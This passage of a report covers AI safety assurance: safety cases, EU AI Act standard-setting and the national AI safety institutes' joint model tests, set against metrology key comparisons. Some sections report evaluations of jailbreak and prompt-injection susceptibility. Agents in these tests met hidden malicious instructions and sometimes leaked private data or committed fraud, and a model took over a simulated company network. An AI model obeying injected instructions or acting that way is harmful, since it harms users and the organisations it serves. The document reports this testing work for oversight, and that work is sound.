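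Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so older miles may not describe the present system. Waymo replies that dividing its miles by software version would leave too few for reliable statistics, so it approves each new version using a safety case with its own tests and acceptance criteria. That is reasonable, but it means that even the largest road record can't replace the engineering argument. The June changes show why regulators need to see that argument, since cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

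### Turning broad aims into criteria

Few AI products have safety standards comparable to those for cars. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* found that existing standards mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models or metrics. Fraunhofer's Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), one of the leaders of KI Absicherung, has written a catalogue that developers and auditors can use for almost any application of machine learning.

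*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for assessing AI systems against six aims: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It sets out four steps. The assessor analyses the risks under each aim, sets objectives that are measurable if possible, lists what the developer has done to meet them, and argues from this evidence that the developer has met them. The argument also covers conflicts between objectives. For example, publishing more detail about a model makes it more transparent but may help attackers.

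Poretschkin and colleagues use machine translation as an example of a measurable objective. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. They cite a recommended minimum of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, where mistakes do more harm, so the same software can be good enough for posts but not for letters.

A score of 45 would still be a poor safety test by itself. A translation that changes a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams might differ from the human version by one word and lose little of its score. An assessor could add a criterion for this hazard, such as no wrong doses in 3,000 randomly chosen letters. By the 3/n rule, a pass would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one letter in 1,000 contains a wrong dose. The hospital would then have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

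The catalogue helps an assessor ask for such criteria but leaves most of the thresholds open. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a tool that analyses job applications must meet different requirements from one that inspects car bodies. But two competent assessors could therefore set different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), an outside review, calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline known to the reviewers, but cumbersome to use. Within each of its six aims, the catalogue groups measures by data, AI component, surrounding system and operation, so a developer who wants to check only the data has to consult all six chapters. Fraunhofer has tried the catalogue in pilot assessments with companies. Small firms may well need outside help to use it.

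### When there is no operating domain

A general-purpose model can translate a medical letter, write software and advise a teenager. Its developer can't list the conditions of use as the designer of an automated shuttle can, and this affects every later step. Without a stated use, the list of hazards is open-ended. Requirements are also hard to define, since a detailed answer about poisons may be useful to a toxicologist but dangerous to give to someone else.

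The statistics are also a problem, because the 3/n rule only applies to trials drawn from the conditions of use, and nobody knows what people will ask a model next year. The number of trials is less of an obstacle, since a model can answer three million questions much faster than a fleet can drive 750 million kilometres. Some users will also search deliberately for failures, and a model that fails once in a million ordinary requests could fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. Even one failure in a million would mean 100 failures a day if the model handled 100 million requests daily.

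Safety engineers would answer that the developer of a product should restrict how the model is used and then assure the whole system, including the people and software around the model, rather than try to assure the model by itself. For example, a hospital could use a general-purpose model only to translate discharge letters from German into English. A simple program could compare every number in the two versions, and a clinician could read each translation before it goes out. The hospital could then list the hazards, test the system on real letters and apply the catalogue, much as it would with a purpose-built translator.

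This is good advice for many products, because the checks around the model can be much simpler than the model. A program that compares numbers needs no medical knowledge, and its errors are unlikely to resemble the model's. A second language model would be a less reliable check. If it was trained on much of the same text, it might make the same mistakes, as the networks in the Wuppertal experiments did.

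The restriction also has to hold in practice. A shuttle can use its map to tell when it has left its permitted streets, but software can't always tell whether a request falls within the permitted use. A discharge letter might contain a sentence that instructs the model to do something else. The hospital must also find out when the supplier changes the model, because its earlier test results will be for a version it no longer uses.

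Restricting one product doesn't limit other uses of the same model. A hospital's careful safety case doesn't prevent a criminal from using the model to attack a company network, and a developer that has released the weights can't enforce any restriction. Someone therefore still has to assess the model before its release.

AI safety institutes have begun to adapt the safety case to this task. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) refers to a template by Britain's AISI for an "inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do a particular kind of harm. Testers can then examine a short list of dangerous abilities one at a time, instead of an unlimited list of uses. But the argument fails once a model has one of these abilities, as Mythos Preview did when it took over AISI's simulated company network. The developer then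 has to show that its safeguards will stop people who try to get around them, which it can't do by counting ordinary, trouble-free conversations.

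## European standards for the AI Act and who writes them

Fraunhofer's catalogue leaves most thresholds to the assessor. For some products, the EU wants standards to settle such questions in advance. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Many of these requirements are broad. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It leaves the details to harmonised standards, which private standards organisations write at the EU's request.

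### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have regulated products by setting "essential requirements", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked a standards organisation to work out the technical detail. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, France's AFNOR and Britain's BSI. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

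The national bodies appoint experts to the committee's working groups, which draft the standard. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then normally vote on it. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

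A company may ignore the standard and show in some other way that it complies with the Act, but this is harder and few are likely to do it. For most high-risk systems, the company also does its own conformity assessment, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). An outside certifier may never examine the product, which makes the wording of the standard very important.

### One standard from request to citation

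Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing, checking and maintaining their AI. EN 18286 sets out what a quality management system should contain. It is the first standard the Commission has cited under the Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
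| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds gaps |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request to match the final Act |
| Late 2025 | CEN and CENELEC open the public enquiry on EN 18286 |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The date of the vote comes from iTeh's standards catalogue, and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took about 41 months, roughly 30 of them before the public enquiry. For the first 14 months, the experts were writing a standard for a law whose text was not yet final.

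An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023, and adopting it would have been quicker. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had ruled this out because the standard and the Act have different objectives and define "risk" differently. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a company's management system may mainly protect the company.

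The presumption of conformity under EN 18286 covers only the quality management system, so a company must still show that its product is accurate, secure and trained on suitable data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". Complying with EN 18286, like holding the process certificate from France's LNE, can't show that a particular system works well.

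Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard has to be an exception, because Article 17 of the Act is about the company. The standards that deal more directly with products were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards, counted 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development in July. Most of the published ones, including one on the skills a professional AI ethicist needs, have no legal effect under the Act.

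### Who sits on the committee

No official figures show who employs the experts on JTC 21. The committee's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert. Under its code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they were involved in the committee:

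| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives work for American corporations, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM. But people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical of the membership, and consultants in particular have a commercial reason to mention it.

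The Commission pointed the Ombudsman to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, however, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

Both counts could be accurate if they classify consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample counted as independents, company employees would make up only 38% of it. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, and the committee's rules don't require consultants to name their clients publicly, so either count could understate the companies' share.

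### Membership and influence

The number of seats a company holds is an imperfect measure of its influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews offer some evidence on how companies use their seats. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries raise the same point at a meeting, and later realising that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts from an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, and so set the terms of the discussion.

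These accounts are plausible, but they come from a few people, some of them critics of the industry, and they describe tactics rather than results. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, told the Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, but in the case of EN 18286, the Commission went against that preference by rejecting ISO/IEC 42001.

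Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays these two groups and two others, for trade unions and the environment, a combined average of about €4.2 million a year. The money has to cover their work on standards for every kind of product, so they can't send as many experts as large companies do.

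To measure influence properly, a researcher would compare successive drafts and count how many of each participant's proposals were kept. The researcher would need the comments and minutes, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

The Commission's case for withholding comments on a standard is weaker once it has cited that standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Since the finished text must be available anyway, publishing the comments and the names of the commenters' employers would probably do little further commercial harm.

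The Ombudsman opened her inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and composition. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

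### What the public laboratories contribute

The missing list of employers also makes it impossible to count the experts from engineering laboratories. LNE advertises its own seats on JTC 21, on AFNOR's AI committee and on the international committee that produced ISO/IEC 42001 (LNE, 2024). Delaborde writes in *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l’IA* that LNE's official tasks include technical help with drafting standards. These sources don't show which passages, if any, LNE wrote.

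Although the AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, British laboratories can take part too because BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC. James Davenport of the University of Bath leads one of the JTC 21 working groups. The AI Standards Hub, which NPL helped to found, keeps a database of AI standards and trains people to help write them, but doesn't write any itself. NPL bases its case for a larger role partly on international cooperation. Duncan argues in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that metrology institutes already work together through organisations such as EURAMET, their European association, and so could help countries agree on vocabulary and procedures.

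Measurement experts are needed. Davenport's slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, outline a draft standard on bias in AI systems and their data. The note "help welcomed" appears beside the section on measures of bias.

The choice of measure matters because the ratio between groups' error rates can depend heavily on the match threshold, as NPL's face-recognition test showed. If a standard required only that ratio, a company could choose the threshold that gave the most flattering result. A laboratory that has run such tests would know to specify the threshold or require results across a range of thresholds.

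The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, has the clearest documented role of any public laboratory, which is to review standards rather than draft them. In February 2025, about a dozen of its staff and officials from the Commission's digital department reviewed every draft standard for the Act. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Their checklist included whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, which are familiar questions in metrology.

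The Commission's power as a reviewer is limited, however. It can refuse to cite a standard with a vague test, but it has no authority to write a better one into the text. Its seven observers on the committee can't vote or draft. If the finished standards are inadequate, the Commission could issue its own "common specifications" under the Act, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

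### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. The European Parliament's research service gives the extended deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. Most of the standards were not finished by either date.

A shortage of people is one reason. Aufrant, an expert on the committee, wrote that it didn't have enough experts to meet the diverse needs in the Commission's request, and began to recruit and train more. Davenport's slides include an appeal for more input on how companies should manage their data. Much of this work is slow, and experts have to fit it around their regular jobs, so public laboratories could help by paying staff to do it.

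In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on a delayed standard if the public enquiry went well, though EN 18286 still went to a vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. If the vote were skipped, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. This saves time but disadvantages the people who comment last, often those who could not afford to sit on the committee.

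The EU also changed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the missing standards were one of the reasons. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or law enforcement;
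- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Even this may not be enough. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *Making digital regulation work* that companies need at least 12 months to apply the standards. Kilian has a stake in this, since he heads a company that tests AI and sits on the board of the German AI association, but a year seems reasonable for changing how a company develops and documents its products. On that estimate, the standards for hiring and law enforcement systems needed to be ready by 2 December 2026, but by late October the Commission had cited only one.

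The schedule is tight. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft for public enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286 took about 11 months to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around April 2027, leaving companies about eight months to apply it. Skipping the vote might save a few weeks, but a critical review by the Commission could add more time than that.

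### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead.

Thirteen independent experts led the writing of the code from September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on it. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline but three weeks before the rules began to apply. The work took under ten months, less than a quarter of the time needed for EN 18286.

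Developers can use the code to show that they comply, but only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity. The code's wording also left questions open. Commitment 8 requires developers of the most capable models to decide who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret the commitment and what developers should do first. It drew on practice in other safety-critical industries and added a detailed checklist. A standards committee might have debated those terms before publication, and such debates are part of the reason committees take so long.

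The experts who led the drafting came mostly from universities and research groups, and none worked for a metrology institute or a testing laboratory. One vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to found Britain's AI Safety Institute and brought some experience from there, but the institute had no formal role in leading the work. Laboratories and institutes could comment like any other participant.

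The dispute over industry influence continued under the faster route. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies had weakened the code.

Experience with standards is therefore an advantage, but mainly for requirements that will stay useful for years. A rule that a company must record who approved a model, or keep test data separate from training data, should still apply after many generations of models. Three years of argument over such a rule can be worthwhile, because national standards bodies across Europe then adopt the same text and courts and regulators recognise it. Requirements such as a list of dangerous abilities to test for may be out of date before the first vote, so they suit the code better, provided that someone keeps revising it.

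### Zero drafts and certification schemes

In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts" of AI standards to try to shorten the slowest part of the process. It consults companies, researchers and others, writes a text, and offers it to standards organisations, where a committee debates and changes it in the usual way. The first topics were how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. A zero draft differs from NIST's own guidance, such as AI 800-2, because NIST gives up control of the text.

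This addresses two of the problems in Europe. About 30 of the 41 months spent on EN 18286 came before the public enquiry, so a good first draft could save more time than skipping the vote. The committee would also have a text to work from before a company could offer its own policy to fill the empty page Shrishak described. But the committee would still have to agree, and a European committee might be wary of a draft from an American agency whose frontier centre is tasked with ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. A joint draft by several countries' metrology institutes could be easier to accept.

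BSI is working on the stage when companies apply standards. In October 2026 it launched three AI testing and certification schemes. A certifier can move faster than a committee because it needs only a set of requirements and customers willing to pay. BSI also publishes the British editions of European standards, so, like LNE, it has a commercial interest in the rules it helps to write.

Buyers should check what such a certificate covers. In July 2026 BSI promoted its edition of EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but the standard gave no such presumption until the Commission cited it in October. The presumption covers only the company's quality management system.

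## Joint tests among the national AI institutes

European countries can accept one another's certificates because they work from a common text. The national AI institutes have no such text, so a government that wants to rely on another country's test of a frontier model has to trust the methods of that country's institute. Since November 2024 the institutes have tried to build that trust by testing models together.

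That month the US commerce and state departments convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network launched with a joint mission statement, more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and the results of a first joint test, according to NIST's fact sheet (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026.

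### Where the institutes sit

Six of the ten members have a clear connection to an engineering laboratory, in one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Country | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an older laboratory | United States | The frontier centre is part of NIST |
| | South Korea | The institute is part of ETRI, the state electronics and telecommunications laboratory |
| Beside one | United Kingdom | AISI and NPL are separate bodies with contracts or budgets from the same ministry |
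| | Canada | The industry ministry's institute uses researchers from the National Research Council, which is also Canada's metrology institute |
| | Australia | The government draws on Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO |
| Federation | France | INESIA includes LNE as one of four members |

Only the United States has put its frontier AI institute inside a national metrology institute. South Korea's institute is in a different laboratory from KRISS, which keeps the country's measurement standards. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits Data61's researchers with technical help in the network's second joint testing exercise.

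LNE's involvement is easier to see in the network's tests than in INESIA's publications. The French contributors to the second and third exercises include Agnès Delaborde, who spoke for LNE at a 2024 meeting described in BIPM's *NMI Directors’ Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*.

Leadership of the joint tests hasn't depended on whether an institute is part of an engineering laboratory. Singapore's institute, which is based at a university, helped lead all three of the network's exercises. The US institute took part only in the first.

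### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about testing procedure rather than the model. On one of these, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one, although Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples.

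The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traces the gap to differences in the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and in how the software extracted its final answer. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The teams' choices in running the test had caused a difference of more than 6 percentage points.

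The remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States deserves more attention than it got. The two institutes reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.5 points, about the sampling error expected with GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. But if both institutes asked the same questions, chance in which questions were included can't explain much of the gap. A difference in method is a more likely cause, perhaps Britain's choice of worked examples.

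On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain obtained a score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States, which had spent extra time improving its prompt, 82.7. The British and American uncertainties were 0.4 and 0.3 points, each less than a twentieth of the gap between their scores. Those uncertainties correctly account for the sampling of questions but leave out the effect of the prompt, which was far larger.

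### Sharing out the languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, involved every member except the United States. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts tested whether the models would help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their instructions. Staff at the participating institutes judged the answers in languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English.

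Few institutes could find readers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili by themselves, so sharing the work made sense. It also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a low score in one language may mean that the model is less safe in it or that its judges are stricter. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. Having two institutes mark the same answers would be a stronger check. Australia and Japan repeated some of the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, but they did so to find out whether the computing set-up affected the results.

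An AI model also marked the answers, and disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu. Often the AI judge had accepted an answer in which the tested model began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway.

### Agents and hacking tasks

The same nine members next tested AI agents, in July 2025. In one half of the exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages using simulated tools, and annotators checked whether they committed fraud or leaked private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a pass rate of 46% in one language has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 54%. Many of the differences between languages could therefore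 be due to chance.

Canada's analysis of the Farsi results shows why a pass rate needs interpretation. When a user's harmless task led the agent to a hidden malicious instruction, both agents passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. If so, they may become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

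Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the other half, using 119 hacking tasks and two open models, E and F. They started from a common set-up, then divided up the settings to vary, such as the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Their statistical analysis estimates the effects of these settings but has no term for the institute that ran the test. The design was efficient for studying settings, but it can't show how well the institutes' results agree.

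Reading the records revealed mistakes in the tests themselves. One task called the file "encrypt.py" "encrypt.txt", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Signs of a faulty test environment appeared in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's.

The evaluation report also contradicts itself. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt model E but not model F, whereas the list of key findings reverses the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary of the nine-participant exercise, repeats the second version. The detailed analysis is probably right, since two separate parts of it agree. The error does little harm because the models are anonymous.

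### Singapore and South Korea compare their pipelines

The most informative comparison involved only two institutes, Singapore's and South Korea's. They agreed on 12 office tasks and three models, then each built its own software to run them (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, an agent had to send meeting notes to another company without revealing that its own employer was thinking of suing that company. Each institute ran every task ten times with each model. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

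| Tasks | Model | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree within 5 percentage points. On South Korea's tasks, Singapore left out 17 runs that had reached its step limit, while South Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted them as failures, its scores would have been closer to South Korea's, at 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within 2 points.

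Model B's results on Singapore's tasks are the exception. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in 100, so the gap is probably real, even though it is the largest of six. Nearly every run was safe on both systems, and the difference came from how often the agent did the task correctly. Several features of the software could be responsible. For example, an AI model played the human user in both systems, but it talked to the agent directly in Singapore's, while the agent had to call it as a tool in South Korea's.

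Both institutes used the same AI model to mark the runs, so any mistake it made consistently would affect both sets of scores and go unnoticed in the comparison. The institutes reduced this risk by having people check a tenth of the runs. The human and AI markers agreed on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Britain's AISI and NIST's frontier centre, then called CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They published their findings a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for letting anyone download it. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026). In 41 tasks based on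 real browser flaws, it never managed the most serious kind of attack, which the best models managed in about 20.

The exercise shows that the two institutes can agree on a public finding within days. But they published a single set of results without saying which institute ran which test, so readers can't tell whether one institute's work confirmed the other's.

### Agreed practices

In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agree. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them:

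- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat them.
- Choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- State uncertainties and make tests resemble real use.
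- Consider different languages and cultures.

The members left other questions open, including how much to reveal about dangerous tests and how to evaluate a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

A first guidance document followed in July, at a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how outside evaluators can make their results comparable, with attention to the settings used to generate a model's answers and the rules for scoring them. Those settings and rules had lowered Singapore's score in 2024. The institutes' next subject is AI agents.

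This advice is sensible, but following it would not guarantee matching results. In 2024 Britain and the United States could have documented their SQuAD2.0 prompts perfectly and still got scores 9 points apart. To get the same score, two institutes also need a fixed protocol and a way to check that each has followed it correctly.

### How metrology institutes check one another

National metrology institutes have a formal procedure for such checks, called a key comparison. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates the system. Suppose several countries want to know whether their measurements of a kilogram agree:

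1. A committee of specialists approves the comparison and chooses a pilot laboratory, which writes the protocol with the participants.
2. The pilot laboratory sends each participant the same metal weight in turn, and measures it again along the way in case its mass has changed. In chemistry, participants may receive matching samples instead.
3. Each institute measures the weight with its own equipment and submits a result and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's.
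4. The participants calculate a reference value from the results.
5. BIPM's public database gives each institute's deviation from the reference value, by name.

The reference value is often a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more. If institute *i* reports a value *x* with standard uncertainty *u*, then

$$x_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\sum_i x_i/u_i^2}{\sum_i 1/u_i^2},\qquad d_i=x_i-x_{\text{ref}},\qquad U(d_i)=2\sqrt{u_i^2-u_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

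Here d is the institute's deviation and U is the uncertainty of d at about 95% confidence. The uncertainty of the reference value comes from $1/u_{\text{ref}}^2=\sum_i 1/u_i^2$.

Suppose three institutes find that the weight is 14, 18 and 61 micrograms heavier than a kilogram, with standard uncertainties of 10, 10 and 20. The reference value is 21 micrograms. The first two institutes deviate from it by 7 and 3 micrograms, well within the 15 that their uncertainties allow. The third deviates by 40, slightly more than the 38 that its uncertainty allows, so it must either find a fault in its method or report a larger uncertainty.

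Under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which the institutes' directors signed in 1999, each institute lists the measurements it can make and how precisely. Experts from other countries check the list against evidence such as comparison results and the institute's quality system. The other signatories then recognise its calibration certificates for those measurements, so an exporter doesn't need a new calibration in every country.

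### What the AI exercises lack

| Step in a key comparison | Joint AI tests |
|---|---|
| Common object | Yes: the same models and tasks |
| Separate measurements | Yes in 2024 and between Singapore and South Korea; only partly in the two 2025 exercises |
| Results submitted before comparing | No such rule in 2024, when the teams met every week |
| Uncertainty with every result | Not for Singapore's 2024 scores |
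| Reference value | No |
| Published deviations | Scores by institute in 2024 and from Singapore and South Korea, but no deviations from a reference |
| Mutual recognition | No |

An open-weight model is a good shared test object, in some ways better than a metal weight, because every institute can have an identical copy at the same time. Institutes still have to run it the same way, since compressed versions of a model and different hosting arrangements were possible causes of disagreement in the 2024 exercise. Models that a company runs on its own servers are less suitable because the company can change them during the comparison.

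Key comparisons and the AI institutes' joint tests differ most in how they handle a result that looks wrong. In a key comparison, the pilot laboratory may ask an institute to check its arithmetic, but it doesn't reveal whether the result was too high or too low. In 2024, Singapore corrected its joint-test score after comparing its work with the other institutes'. That was the right way to find a bug, and Singapore published both scores, but the corrected score isn't evidence of how closely the institutes would have agreed without help.

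A reference value would also be meaningless until the institutes agree on what to measure. A weighted mean of the British and American SQuAD2.0 scores would be about 79.3, which neither institute's prompt would produce. The 2024 exercise most resembles the pilot studies that metrologists run before a formal comparison.

The metrology bodies have taken an interest in AI. At BIPM's 2024 workshop for institute directors, LNE gave a talk on applying metrology to generative AI and Germany's PTB gave one on data quality and reference data, but neither talk involved a comparison between laboratories.

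The institutes could run a small comparison with few new arrangements. They could choose an open-weight model, fix the tasks, prompt and token limit, and send their scores to a coordinator before any of them saw the others'. In 2024 they considered part of this, registering their methods in advance. Full mutual recognition would be much harder. The American government, for example, would have to accept a British test of a new model instead of running its own, and both governments treat the subject as a matter of national security.

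### How strong the evidence of cooperation is

The 2024 exercise and the Singapore–South Korea study are the best evidence, because the institutes published separate scores that could have embarrassed them. The 2025 exercises show that nine members can carry out a large project together, and the Kimi K3 assessment adds evidence that institutes can work quickly. All of these are stronger evidence than the membership list of the American TRAINS Taskforce or an AISI official's seat on a panel at NPL's launch event. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI. Her remark is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show what those countries did afterwards.

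There are better signs that the institutes use one another's tools. South Korea used Inspect, AISI's testing software, to build its half of the comparison with Singapore. The 2025 hacking tests used the American centre's version of one benchmark, although the centre didn't take part. The network's guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2, and NIST said the preliminary consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of its centre's efforts. NIST also said the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network, so other members may want to check that a shared method suits them too.

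It is harder to tell whether anyone acts on another institute's findings. The joint reports compare models, settings and sometimes scores, but they don't record whether a regulator, a buyer or another institute changed a decision as a result.

It is also unclear how much work is duplicated, because the published totals for Britain's AISI and the American centre don't show how many models both have tested. Some duplication is useful, as in a key comparison, where it is deliberate. It is wasted when two institutes test the same model and never compare their results. A shared list of the model versions each has tested, kept private where developers require it, would at least let the institutes find those cases.
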